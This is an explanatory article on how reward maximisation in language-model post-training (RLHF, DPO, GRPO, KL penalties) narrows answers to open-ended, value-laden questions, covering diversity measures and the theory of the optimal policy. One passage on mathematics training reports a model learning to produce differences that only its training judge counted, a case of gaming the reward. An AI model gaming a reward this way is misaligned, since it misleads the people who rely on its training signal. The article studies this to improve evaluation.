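# How reward maximisation narrows language models' answers to open-ended questions

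## Open-ended questions and how reward training treats them

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, much of which uses rewards. The model writes an answer, a scoring procedure grades it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sums and code can be graded by checking whether they are correct, but many of the questions people ask an assistant are open-ended, meaning that they have several substantively different answers a careful person could defend. An open-ended question is also value-laden if the choice among those answers depends partly on moral or political values. Models trained with rewards tend to answer open-ended questions in the same few ways, however often people ask. Researchers call this narrowing "diversity loss" or "mode collapse".

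In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) use the example of a question about how best to reduce income inequality, with four options: increase the minimum wage, expand access to education and job training, implement a universal basic income, or lower taxes on the wealthy to stimulate job creation. They imagine a survey in which 55 per cent of people choose the minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a basic income and 10 per cent the tax cut.

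### Answers as a distribution

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, because it draws each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the question and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and write it as π(y | x), where x is the prompt and y is an answer.

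If the answer is a single letter from A to D, the model's distribution over answers consists of four probabilities. Free text allows too many possible answers to list, but they fall into groups. For example, thousands of differently worded essays could all recommend a higher minimum wage. A mode is a group of similar answers that together have a large share of the probability.

Narrowing means that a model's samples contain fewer substantively different answers, or are spread less evenly among them. Slocum and colleagues illustrate it with a model that puts 99 per cent of its probability on the minimum wage. If ten people separately ask this model the question, all ten will get "minimum wage" about 90 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.25 per cent for a model whose probabilities match the survey. A test that recorded only the most likely answer would not show this difference, because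 the minimum wage leads in both models. The difference may not be obvious from the prose either, because the narrowed model could still write a hundred essays with different openings and examples that all recommend the same policy for the same reasons. Perspective diversity, which is variety in positions and reasons, can therefore disappear even if the wording still varies.

### The training sequence

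A model's distribution of answers develops in stages during training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all the stages for one family of models, whose data and intermediate versions the Allen Institute for AI has made public.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, followed by two shorter runs on selected material. Training reduces the loss, which is large when the model gave low probability to the token that came next. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. If 55 per cent of the documents that took up the inequality question recommended a higher minimum wage, a perfect predictor would recommend it 55 per cent of the time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) note in *Position*, a paper on AI systems that serve people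 with differing values, that this kind of objective encourages a model to learn how a training population speaks. That population is whoever wrote the text, which is different from the public a pollster would sample.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with finished answers, which teaches it to respond as an assistant. The usual form is instruction tuning, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes as supervised training on instruction–response pairs. The loss is again a next-token loss, so the proportions in the data still matter, but the dataset is much smaller and more deliberately chosen. Olmo 3's reasoning model used about 2.3 million examples, and other language models wrote many of the answers.

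Preference training uses data that pair a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to these pairs, then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. The word "preference" can mislead, because an answer may be labelled as preferred based on which model wrote it. Ettinger and colleagues built the 200,000 pairs for their reasoning model largely by taking the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a much weaker model, on the view that the model being trained learns from the contrast in quality.

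The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced. An automatic checker replaces the reward model, and an answer is rewarded only if the checker verifies it, for example by matching the final number to the known solution of a mathematics problem. Olmo 3 extends this stage beyond verifiable rewards. Its roughly 100,000 prompts include general chat as well as mathematics, coding and instruction following, and its rewards come from both checkers and a judge model.

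Developers apply these methods in different orders. Because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets up five paths through the methods, using survey questions about opinions. A finished model's answer to the inequality question therefore gives no direct evidence of which stage produced it.

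### Rewards for answers that no checker can settle

No checker can mark "raise the minimum wage" as correct, so the reward has to come from somewhere else.

RLHF takes it from pairwise choices. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the reward model r learns to assign scores that predict the picks. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

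Equal scores predict an even split, and larger gaps between scores predict more lopsided splits. Suppose raters choosing between the minimum wage and education divide in the survey's proportions, 55 to 20, so that 73 per cent pick the minimum wage. The reward model represents this division of opinion as a score gap of ln(55/20), or about 1.01. The gap would be the same whether the other 27 per cent had a settled conviction about education or found the answers equally good and clicked more or less at random. Sorensen and colleagues object to preference training on this ground, arguing that it implicitly fits the model to an average preference and treats human variation as noise.

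The rater can also be a language model. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to annotate their preference data. Ziems and colleagues explain that in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a set of principles and a language model trained on those principles supplies the rewards.

A rubric reward scores an answer against a list of criteria that a person or another model has written for the prompt. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks add up to a score, sometimes with weights. Researchers have applied this even to moral dilemmas. A good essay for any of the four options could meet criteria such as "Explains how the measure would affect low earners" and "deals with at least one serious objection", but a criterion such as "Recommends a measure that raises wages directly" settles the question in advance. Even with neutral criteria,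 scores may differ because one option is easier to argue well in a few paragraphs or because the judge marks familiar arguments more generously.

### The objective and its penalty

Whatever the source of the reward, RLHF and its relatives train the policy to maximise

E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ] − β · D_KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward r over answers y that the policy π produces for the prompt x. An option that the policy has stopped producing receives no score, so the reward alone cannot bring it back. The second term is the KL penalty. π_ref is the reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as the policy moves away from the reference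 model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for a given divergence. Slocum and colleagues put typical values between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO.

For the inequality question, if the reference model matches the survey and training raises the probability of the minimum-wage answer to 99 per cent, with the other three options sharing the rest, the divergence is about 0.54 (using natural logarithms). The penalty is then roughly 0.05 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 0.005 at β = 0.01, which is small compared with the Bradley–Terry gap of about 1 between the two leading options. Slocum and colleagues prove that the objective can turn a majority preference into near-certainty.

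DPO aims at the same optimum by another route. For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′ its loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − β log[π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] )

which falls as the policy raises the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model. It samples nothing during training. The pairs are fixed in advance, and β does the same work as before.

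The penalty also takes different forms in reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) contrasts the older practice of subtracting it from the reward at each token with adding the KL divergence directly to the loss. Some recipes omit it. For example, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning removes the KL term, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), so nothing explicitly penalises moving away from the reference model.

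### GRPO's group-relative advantage

Maximising an average reward requires deciding which sampled answers did better than expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces that second model with a simple comparison.

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers from the current policy and obtains a reward for each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens in answers with a negative advantage.

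The original mathematics runs used groups of 64 answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage depends entirely on its value relative to other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a judge scores a group of four essays, giving 0.8 to two that favour the minimum wage and 0.7 to two that favour education and training. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the scores were 1 and 0, as for right and wrong solutions to a mathematics problem. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so a slight edge between two defensible answers moves the policy as much as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one. This holds for GRPO as first published, but Olmo 3's variant no longer divides by the group's standard deviation.

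If every answer in the group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. Liu and colleagues point out that the training signal also weakens when most samples select the same option, because the rewards differ less. Once a model recommends the minimum wage nearly every time, GRPO has little signal with which to change its answers, even to make them varied again.

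### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether narrowing is a loss depends on what the model ought to produce. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if people can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population agree with it. Developers may further restrict what counts as reasonable, for safety for instance. The paper then defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic.

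Under distributional pluralism, the model is as likely to give each answer as a stated reference population is. For the inequality question, it would give the four answers with probabilities of 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The definition is exact and easy to test against a survey, but many open-ended questions have no survey. There is also no obvious population to choose for a general assistant with users in many countries. Matching a population also means repeating its harmful opinions in proportion, unless developers exclude some answers first.

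Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. A single response or a set of responses meets the standard if it contains all the reasonable answers. The answers need not appear in proportion to their support, so the tax cut is included alongside the minimum wage. It is difficult to decide which answers count as reasonable. The tax cut would qualify if an answer needed the support of 10 per cent of the public, but not if it needed 15 per cent. Including too many answers produces false balance, and Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a response might state how much support or certainty each answer has.

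Steerable pluralism means that a model asked to answer from a given perspective, such as a political school of thought or a particular culture, produces a response that faithfully follows from it. A user who asks for the best case for a basic income should get that case, without the response returning to the minimum wage halfway through. Developers must decide which perspectives to allow, and defining a perspective broadly makes the model more likely to caricature the people who hold it.

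A model can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another, because variety across samples differs from variety within one answer. A model that always answers the inequality question with the same even-handed account of all four options satisfies Overton pluralism, but its answers do not vary. A model that recommends a single option, drawn afresh each time in the survey's proportions, satisfies distributional pluralism, but each person who asks once hears only one view. Counting distinct answers across samples would favour the second model, although a user learns of more alternatives from the first.

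## How the variety of answers is measured

Every measure of variety depends on a rule for when two answers count as different. One approach is to read the sampled answers and label each with the position it takes. For the inequality question, the labels could be the four options in the imagined survey, chosen by 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of people. Labelling takes time, so many researchers compute variety directly from the text, though this can count a rewording as a new position.

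### Labelled counts and the effective number of answers

The simplest statistic is the number of distinct positions in a sample of answers. It doesn't measure how evenly the answers are divided among those positions, so the tax cut adds one to the count whether a model recommends it in 1% of its answers or 25%.

The effective number of answers corrects for this. If position i has share p_i, the entropy of the shares is

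H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

and the effective number is e^H. For the survey, H = 0.329 + 0.322 + 0.285 + 0.230 = 1.166, and e^1.166 is about 3.2. The survey's answers are therefore as varied as an even split among 3.2 positions. Four equally common positions would give 4, and a model that always gave the same answer would score 1. The measure comes from ecology, where it counts species. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that effective numbers allow comparisons by ratio, because doubling the number of equally common groups doubles the score.

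A related statistic is the chance that two randomly drawn answers take different positions, 1 − Σ p_i². *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) uses it on problem-solving tasks with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points have the same colour. The paper computes it among correct answers only, because a plain count of distinct correct answers goes up whenever a model becomes more accurate. Refusals cause a similar problem with open-ended questions. A model that declines to take a position half the time will show fewer positions in 16 samples, even if its remaining answers are just as varied, so the refusal rate should be reported separately.

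The measured variety depends on how answers are divided into categories. Splitting "education and job training" into two options would raise the effective number even if the model stayed the same. Labels for recommendations also leave out reasons. An essay that defends the minimum wage on grounds of fairness and one that defends it as a boost to consumer spending would count as the same answer. Measuring perspective diversity requires labels for both recommendations and reasons.

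### Distance from a surveyed population

An effective number does not depend on which positions are common. If a model gave the tax cut 55 per cent of its answers and the minimum wage 10 per cent, it would still score 3.2. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that their measurements of the Olmo 3 models can detect that a model's answers have narrowed, but not which perspectives have gone.

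Comparing the model's shares with a survey's fills that gap. A common measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change for the shares to match.

| Model's shares (minimum wage, education, basic income, tax cut) | Effective number | Chance that two answers differ | Distance from the survey |
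|---|---|---|---|
| 55, 20, 15, 10 | 3.2 | 62.5% | 0 |
| 99, with the rest sharing 1 | 1.07 | 2% | 0.44 |
| 10, 20, 15, 55 | 3.2 | 62.5% | 0.45 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 4 | 75% | 0.30 |

By this distance, the model with the first and last shares swapped is slightly further from the public than the model that nearly always recommends the minimum wage. The evenly split model has the most variety, yet its distance from the survey is still 0.30. Distance from a population is therefore the natural test of distributional pluralism but a poor test of variety. The comparison can also mislead if the model picks a letter from the survey's list of options, because it may choose differently in an essay.

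### Measures computed from the text

**Token entropy** is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over an answer. It takes almost no extra compute during training, but it requires access to the probabilities. If the answer is a single letter, token entropy is the same H as before, 1.17 for a model that matches the survey. In an essay, it can understate or overstate the variety of recommendations. Suppose the recommendation depends on one token in an essay of 300, and the model is certain of every other token once it has chosen. A model that matches the survey would average 0.004 per token. A model that always recommends the minimum wage, but chooses evenly between two synonyms at 60 of the 300 tokens, would average about 0.14.

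**Distinct n-grams** measure repetition in wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, and the usual score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so the raw ratio falls with length. Karouzos and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of different n-grams, U, by the number expected from T random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

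U / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

The score is an average over n-grams with n from 1 to 5. It detects stock phrases but is a poor measure of whether answers take different positions. "Raise the wage floor" and "lift minimum pay" express the same position but share no words, while adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning and leaves most of its n-grams intact. In Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues found that variety in wording held steady or rose while variety in meaning fell.

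**Mean embedding distance** is meant to measure how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

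Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, becomes less sensitive as variety grows. With two equally common and wholly dissimilar groups of answers, it is about 0.5 in a large sample. With four groups it is 0.75, and with eight it is 0.875, so each doubling adds less. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared it with 20 other embedding-based measures. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one respect: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. Several measures, including the Vendi score, ranked the sets more accurately than mean pairwise distance did. Its performance also depended on the embedding model, as it was weak on both the number of topics and evenness with one model but reasonable on both with another. Positions on a single question are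 probably harder to tell apart than encyclopaedia topics, so all these measures may be less accurate when applied to them.

**The Vendi score**, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, is an effective number that needs no labels. Take n answers and put their pairwise similarities in an n × n matrix, with ones on the diagonal. Divide the matrix by n and find its eigenvalues, which sum to one. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

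exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

The Vendi score is 1 if all n answers are identical and n if they are all completely dissimilar. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) interprets a score of v as meaning that the sample is as diverse as v completely dissimilar items. If answers in the same position had similarity 1 and all other pairs had similarity 0, the eigenvalues would be each position's share of the answers, and the survey would again score 3.2.

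Real embeddings are rarely so neat, because essays on the same question have much in common whatever they recommend. For example, one sample of 16 answers might contain four identical copies of an essay for each of the four options, with a similarity of 0.7 between essays for different options. Another might contain 16 differently worded essays that all recommend the minimum wage, with a similarity of 0.85 between any two. The Vendi score is slightly higher for the sample with one position (2.20) than for the sample with four (2.18), but mean embedding distance is higher for the sample with four (0.24) than for the sample with one (0.15). Karouzos and colleagues compute both measures from the same similarities and warn that agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

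Effective numbers calculated in different ways are not interchangeable. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) examined 73 website designs. It found 12.0 effective designs using a version of the Vendi score, but 8.0 or 6.0, depending on the formula, when the same designs were sorted into groups.

**Contradiction scores** use a natural language inference classifier, a model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment, and average the result over both orders of the pair. They then average over all pairs and subtract that average from 1. A score near 0 means that the answers entail one another, a score of 1 means that entailment and contradiction are equally likely on average, and a higher score means that contradiction is more likely.

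This comes closer to measuring disagreement than word counts do, but many open-ended answers differ without contradicting each other. A government could both raise the minimum wage and expand job training, so two essays that each recommend one of these policies might score as neutral. Because the classifier learned from single sentences, Karouzos and colleagues compare essays sentence by sentence, in order. Two essays that make the same points in a different order can therefore look less alike than they are. Where a model's answers did contradict one another, the researchers could not tell whether the answers reflected a range of stances or incoherence.

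### Strategy and phrasing in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of these measures, because people can set aside wrong answers and compare the methods used in the correct ones. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Seventeen annotators judged 80 pairs of solutions, two annotators to each pair, and the two agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs.

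Neither word overlap nor embedding distance matched these judgements reliably. One reason was that most solutions to a problem restate its conditions and include the same routine steps. The other was that light rewording could push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

To work at a larger scale, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, sort solutions by approach. Its sorting matched the human labels on 85 per cent of the pairs. The researchers then built sets of four solutions and checked whether each measure gave a higher score to the set with more approaches. The existing measures usually scored sets with two approaches above sets with one, but they did much worse when comparing two approaches with three, or three with four.

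The same gap appeared in training. Lee and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems and estimated how many different approaches would appear among 16 correct solutions to the same problem. The estimate was 2.30 before training, 1.79 after ordinary GRPO, and 1.52 after GRPO with an added reward for varied wording. Repeated runs gave similar enough results for the two trained models that the added reward may not have affected the number of approaches. The reward did make the wording more varied, but between steps 25 and 100, 80.6 per cent of the gain in textual variety came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

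Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding variety in approach directly, with a smaller language model as the judge. Over training, the number of approaches fell by 18 per cent as counted by that judge, but by 38 per cent as counted by GPT-5.2, which had no part in the reward. The model had learned to produce differences that only the training judge counted, which is a reason to evaluate any such reward with a separate judge.

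Text-based measures probably also fail on open-ended questions, because scaffolding and paraphrase are at least as common in essays about inequality as in algebra. The judge's accuracy may not carry over to these questions. Even within mathematics, annotators agreed on 91 per cent of pairs in intermediate algebra but only 67 per cent in geometry and in counting and probability. A judge that sorts moral or political positions therefore needs to be checked separately against human labels.

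### Baselines, sample sizes and temperature

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model. Answers from different people to the same prompts averaged 0.657, so much of the 0.857 comes from sharing a prompt. It is fairer to compare different people with different models, whose answers averaged 0.750.

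Answers to unrelated prompts are a poor baseline for judging similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) puts their median similarity at about 0.11, which any person or model will exceed by staying on topic. It proposes a baseline of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as metaphors of time as a river and as a thief. The choice of baseline matters for the dispute over how similar two answers must be to count as "the same idea".

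Models must also be compared on the same number of answers. A model that matched the inequality survey would show, on average, 2.4 of the four positions in four answers and 3.7 in 16. The model that recommends the minimum wage 99 per cent of the time would show 1.2 in 16 answers but 3.5 in 512, so a large enough sample could make it look almost as varied as the public. The Vendi score also rises with sample size. For the differently worded minimum-wage essays, it would rise from 2.20 with 16 essays to 2.80 with 64. The chance that two answers differ is much more stable. It changed by at most 0.010 when d'Aliberti and colleagues increased their samples from eight to 32 per problem.

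Finally, researchers need to state the sampling temperature. Before the model draws each token, a temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, the version that has had only pretraining. If a model chose a single letter in the survey's proportions, a temperature of 0.6 would change its shares to about 74, 14, 8 and 4 per cent and cut the effective number from 3.2 to 2.3. They also used top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent. Applied after the temperature, it would remove the tax cut and reduce the effective number to 2.0, although the model itself would be unchanged.

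## Why maximising reward narrows answers: the theory

Reward training can narrow a model's answers in two ways. A narrow distribution of answers may score highest on the objective, in which case even perfect training would produce one. Alternatively, the objective may allow varied answers, but the training algorithm loses some of them. A better algorithm would help only in the second case.

### Reward without a penalty

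The simplest case is training with no KL penalty. The policy's average reward is then Σ π(y) r(y), a weighted average of the rewards for individual answers. It cannot exceed the highest of those rewards, and reaches it only if the policy never gives a lower-scoring answer. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51 per cent of raters and the other by 49 per cent. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so the policy that maximises average reward gives that answer every time.

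If several answers tie for the highest reward, the objective does not determine how often each should appear. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that when a checker awards 1 or 0, every distribution over the answers that earn 1 has the same average reward, whether it covers all of them or only one. If a rubric gives full marks to a good essay for any of the four options in the inequality question, a policy that always recommends the minimum wage earns the same reward as one that matches the survey.

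### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a penalty of strength β, the objective for a single prompt is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The denominator is a weight for each answer. Dividing the weights by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

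π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of this distribution, the objective is

J(π) = β ln Z − β D_KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum. Physicists have long known the formula for π* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to papers from 2005 and 2007.

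Maximising a penalised reward therefore amounts to matching a particular distribution, though not one that anybody chose for its variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study its shape by comparing two answers at a time, which removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the rewards differ, the exponential multiplies that ratio, as follows:

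| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |

A judge model might easily create a gap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 by marking a familiar argument a little more generously. Suppose the reference model recommends the minimum wage and education in the survey's ratio of 55 to 20, and the judge scores education essays 0.05 higher. At β = 0.1, the minimum wage remains the more common recommendation, but at β = 0.01, education is recommended 54 times as often. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β as a knob for choosing between common answers with lower rewards and rare answers with higher ones. Two such answers are equally likely only when the reward gap equals β times the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. In their example, with rewards of 0.75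 and 1.0, this happened at β of about 0.13.

The formula uses unscaled rewards, whereas GRPO as first published rescales them. If the answers in a large group earn only two different rewards, the rescaled gap is always at least 2. Because this version of GRPO adds the penalty separately to the loss, reward and penalty balance only after the ratio has grown by a factor of at least e^(2/β), which is nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. When the reward gaps are small, the table therefore understates how much this version would narrow answers if training continued until reward and penalty balanced.

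Equal rewards, by contrast, preserve the variety among correct answers. Dymetman shows that as β falls towards zero, the optimum under a right-or-wrong checker approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with all its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues still count equal rewards as a cause of collapse, because an answer that was rare at the start remains rare however good it is. But that unevenness was already in the reference model, and training only failed to correct it. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of rare good answers so that the optimum gives all good answers the same probability.

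### Reversing the divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. The usual penalty, D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL, and D_KL(π_ref ‖ π) is the forward KL. Textbooks call fitting a distribution by reverse KL "mode-seeking" and by forward KL "mass-covering", which suggests that switching to a forward KL penalty would restore variety. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the mode-seeking reverse KL that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises.

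GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that this intuition carries over to penalised rewards. The textbook contrast arises when the distribution being fitted is too simple to match its target, as when a single bell curve has to approximate two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either divergence. The target itself then matters most, and changing the penalty changes the target. With a forward penalty the optimum is

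π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. Tied answers again keep their reference ratio. For answers with different rewards, the forward penalty is gentler but does not prevent concentration. Take two answers that are equally likely in the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.05. At β = 0.1 both penalties give a split of about 62 to 38. At β = 0.01 the reverse penalty gives 99.3 to 0.7 and the forward penalty 91 to 9, and at β = 0.001 even the forward penalty gives 99 to 1.

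GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that training with a forward KL penalty does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so we have no reason to expect it to cover every mode. They add that GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty may already behave like a forward KL by accident.

### From a majority to near-certainty

In RLHF, reward gaps come from disagreement among raters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a share p of raters prefers y to y′, the gap in reward is ln(p/(1 − p)). Putting this into the ratio formula gives

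π*(y) / π*(y′) = [ π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′) ] · ( p / (1 − p) )^(1/β)

The optimum therefore raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues give an example in which raters split 80 to 20 between two answers. At β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so a model that started with equal probabilities would give the majority's answer 99.9999 per cent of the time. A near-even split of 51 to 49 becomes only 60 to 40 at β = 0.1, but 98 to 2 at β = 0.01.

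The same calculation works for the inequality question under four assumptions:

- Whenever raters compare essays for two of the options, they divide in the survey's proportions.
- All essays for the same option earn the same reward.
- The reward model learns these preferences exactly.
- Training reaches the optimum.

The exponential of each option's reward is then proportional to its share of the survey. The results for two reference models, one that recommends each option equally often and one that matches the survey, are:

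| β and reference model | Minimum wage | Education | Basic income | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, equal shares | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| β = 1, matches survey | 80.7% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| β = 0.1, equal shares | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% |
| β = 0.1, matches survey | 99.998% | 0.001% | 0.00006% | 0.0000007% |

If the model always answers "the minimum wage" instead of matching the survey's shares, its average reward rises by 0.57, while the penalty is only 0.06 at β = 0.1. At β = 1, the penalty would be slightly larger than the gain.

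*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives a non-zero probability to every answer that the reference model could produce. The probabilities are indeed non-zero, but this guarantee is very weak. In the third row of the table, the tax cut has a probability of about one in 25 million.

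The first assumption is the most doubtful, because raters compare particular texts and may choose the clearer essay rather than the policy they support. If the essays were equally good and raters ignored their own politics, the reward gaps would be zero and the optimum would keep the reference model's shares. Slocum and colleagues also accept that some amplification can be useful. Where raters disagree because of random mistakes, raising the odds to a power removes noise, as a majority vote does, but it suppresses sincere minority views just as strongly.

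### What the reference model contributes

Even when β = 1, the model in the second row of the table recommends the minimum wage 81 per cent of the time, although both the raters and the reference model put it at 55 per cent. The optimum multiplies the two sets of shares, so it counts the same majority twice. Xiao and colleagues identify this as a bias that remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. With two answers and β = 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' preference only if the reference model gave both answers equal probability.

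Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form "preference collapse", in which the trained model virtually disregards a minority preference. If the reference model gives one of two answers zero probability, no finite reward can raise it. If the reference model favours one answer 99 to 1 and the raters are evenly split, the trained model also favours that answer 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL penalty with any other f-divergence does not remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the target of the training remains biased.

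Xiao and colleagues also looked for such imbalances in two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and compared their relative probabilities. The reference model's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that a likely explanation is that a response's probability shrinks rapidly with length, which makes the result weaker evidence about opinions than it may appear. Two essays that recommend the same policy could differ in probability by a factor of billions because one has an extra paragraph. The experiment did not measure the total probability of all the essays that take a given position, which is what matters for open-ended questions.

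A developer cannot solve both problems by adjusting β. A smaller β weakens the reference model's influence but amplifies majorities, and a larger β does the reverse. Slocum and colleagues trace the difficulty to the penalty's two components:

−D_KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which rewards variety, and the sum rewards answers that were already likely. A single coefficient scales both terms. Soft preference learning gives each term its own coefficient. Xiao and colleagues instead propose a penalty that makes the optimum match the raters' preferences.

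### Optima that a model cannot reach

These results assume that the model can represent the optimal distribution. Dymetman argues that language models often cannot. Memorising one acceptable answer is much easier than reproducing the filtered model, which requires the trained model to get the probabilities right at every point where acceptable answers diverge. For some checkers, no model that writes one token at a time can do this.

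If training cannot reach the exact optimum, a small β favours whichever achievable policy makes the fewest mistakes, almost regardless of its variety. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible answers, three of them acceptable. One policy gives acceptable answers 93 per cent of the time and stays close to the filtered model, at a total variation distance of 0.07. Another gives acceptable answers 98 per cent of the time but puts most of its probability on a single answer, and its distance from the filtered model is 0.54. Once β is small enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

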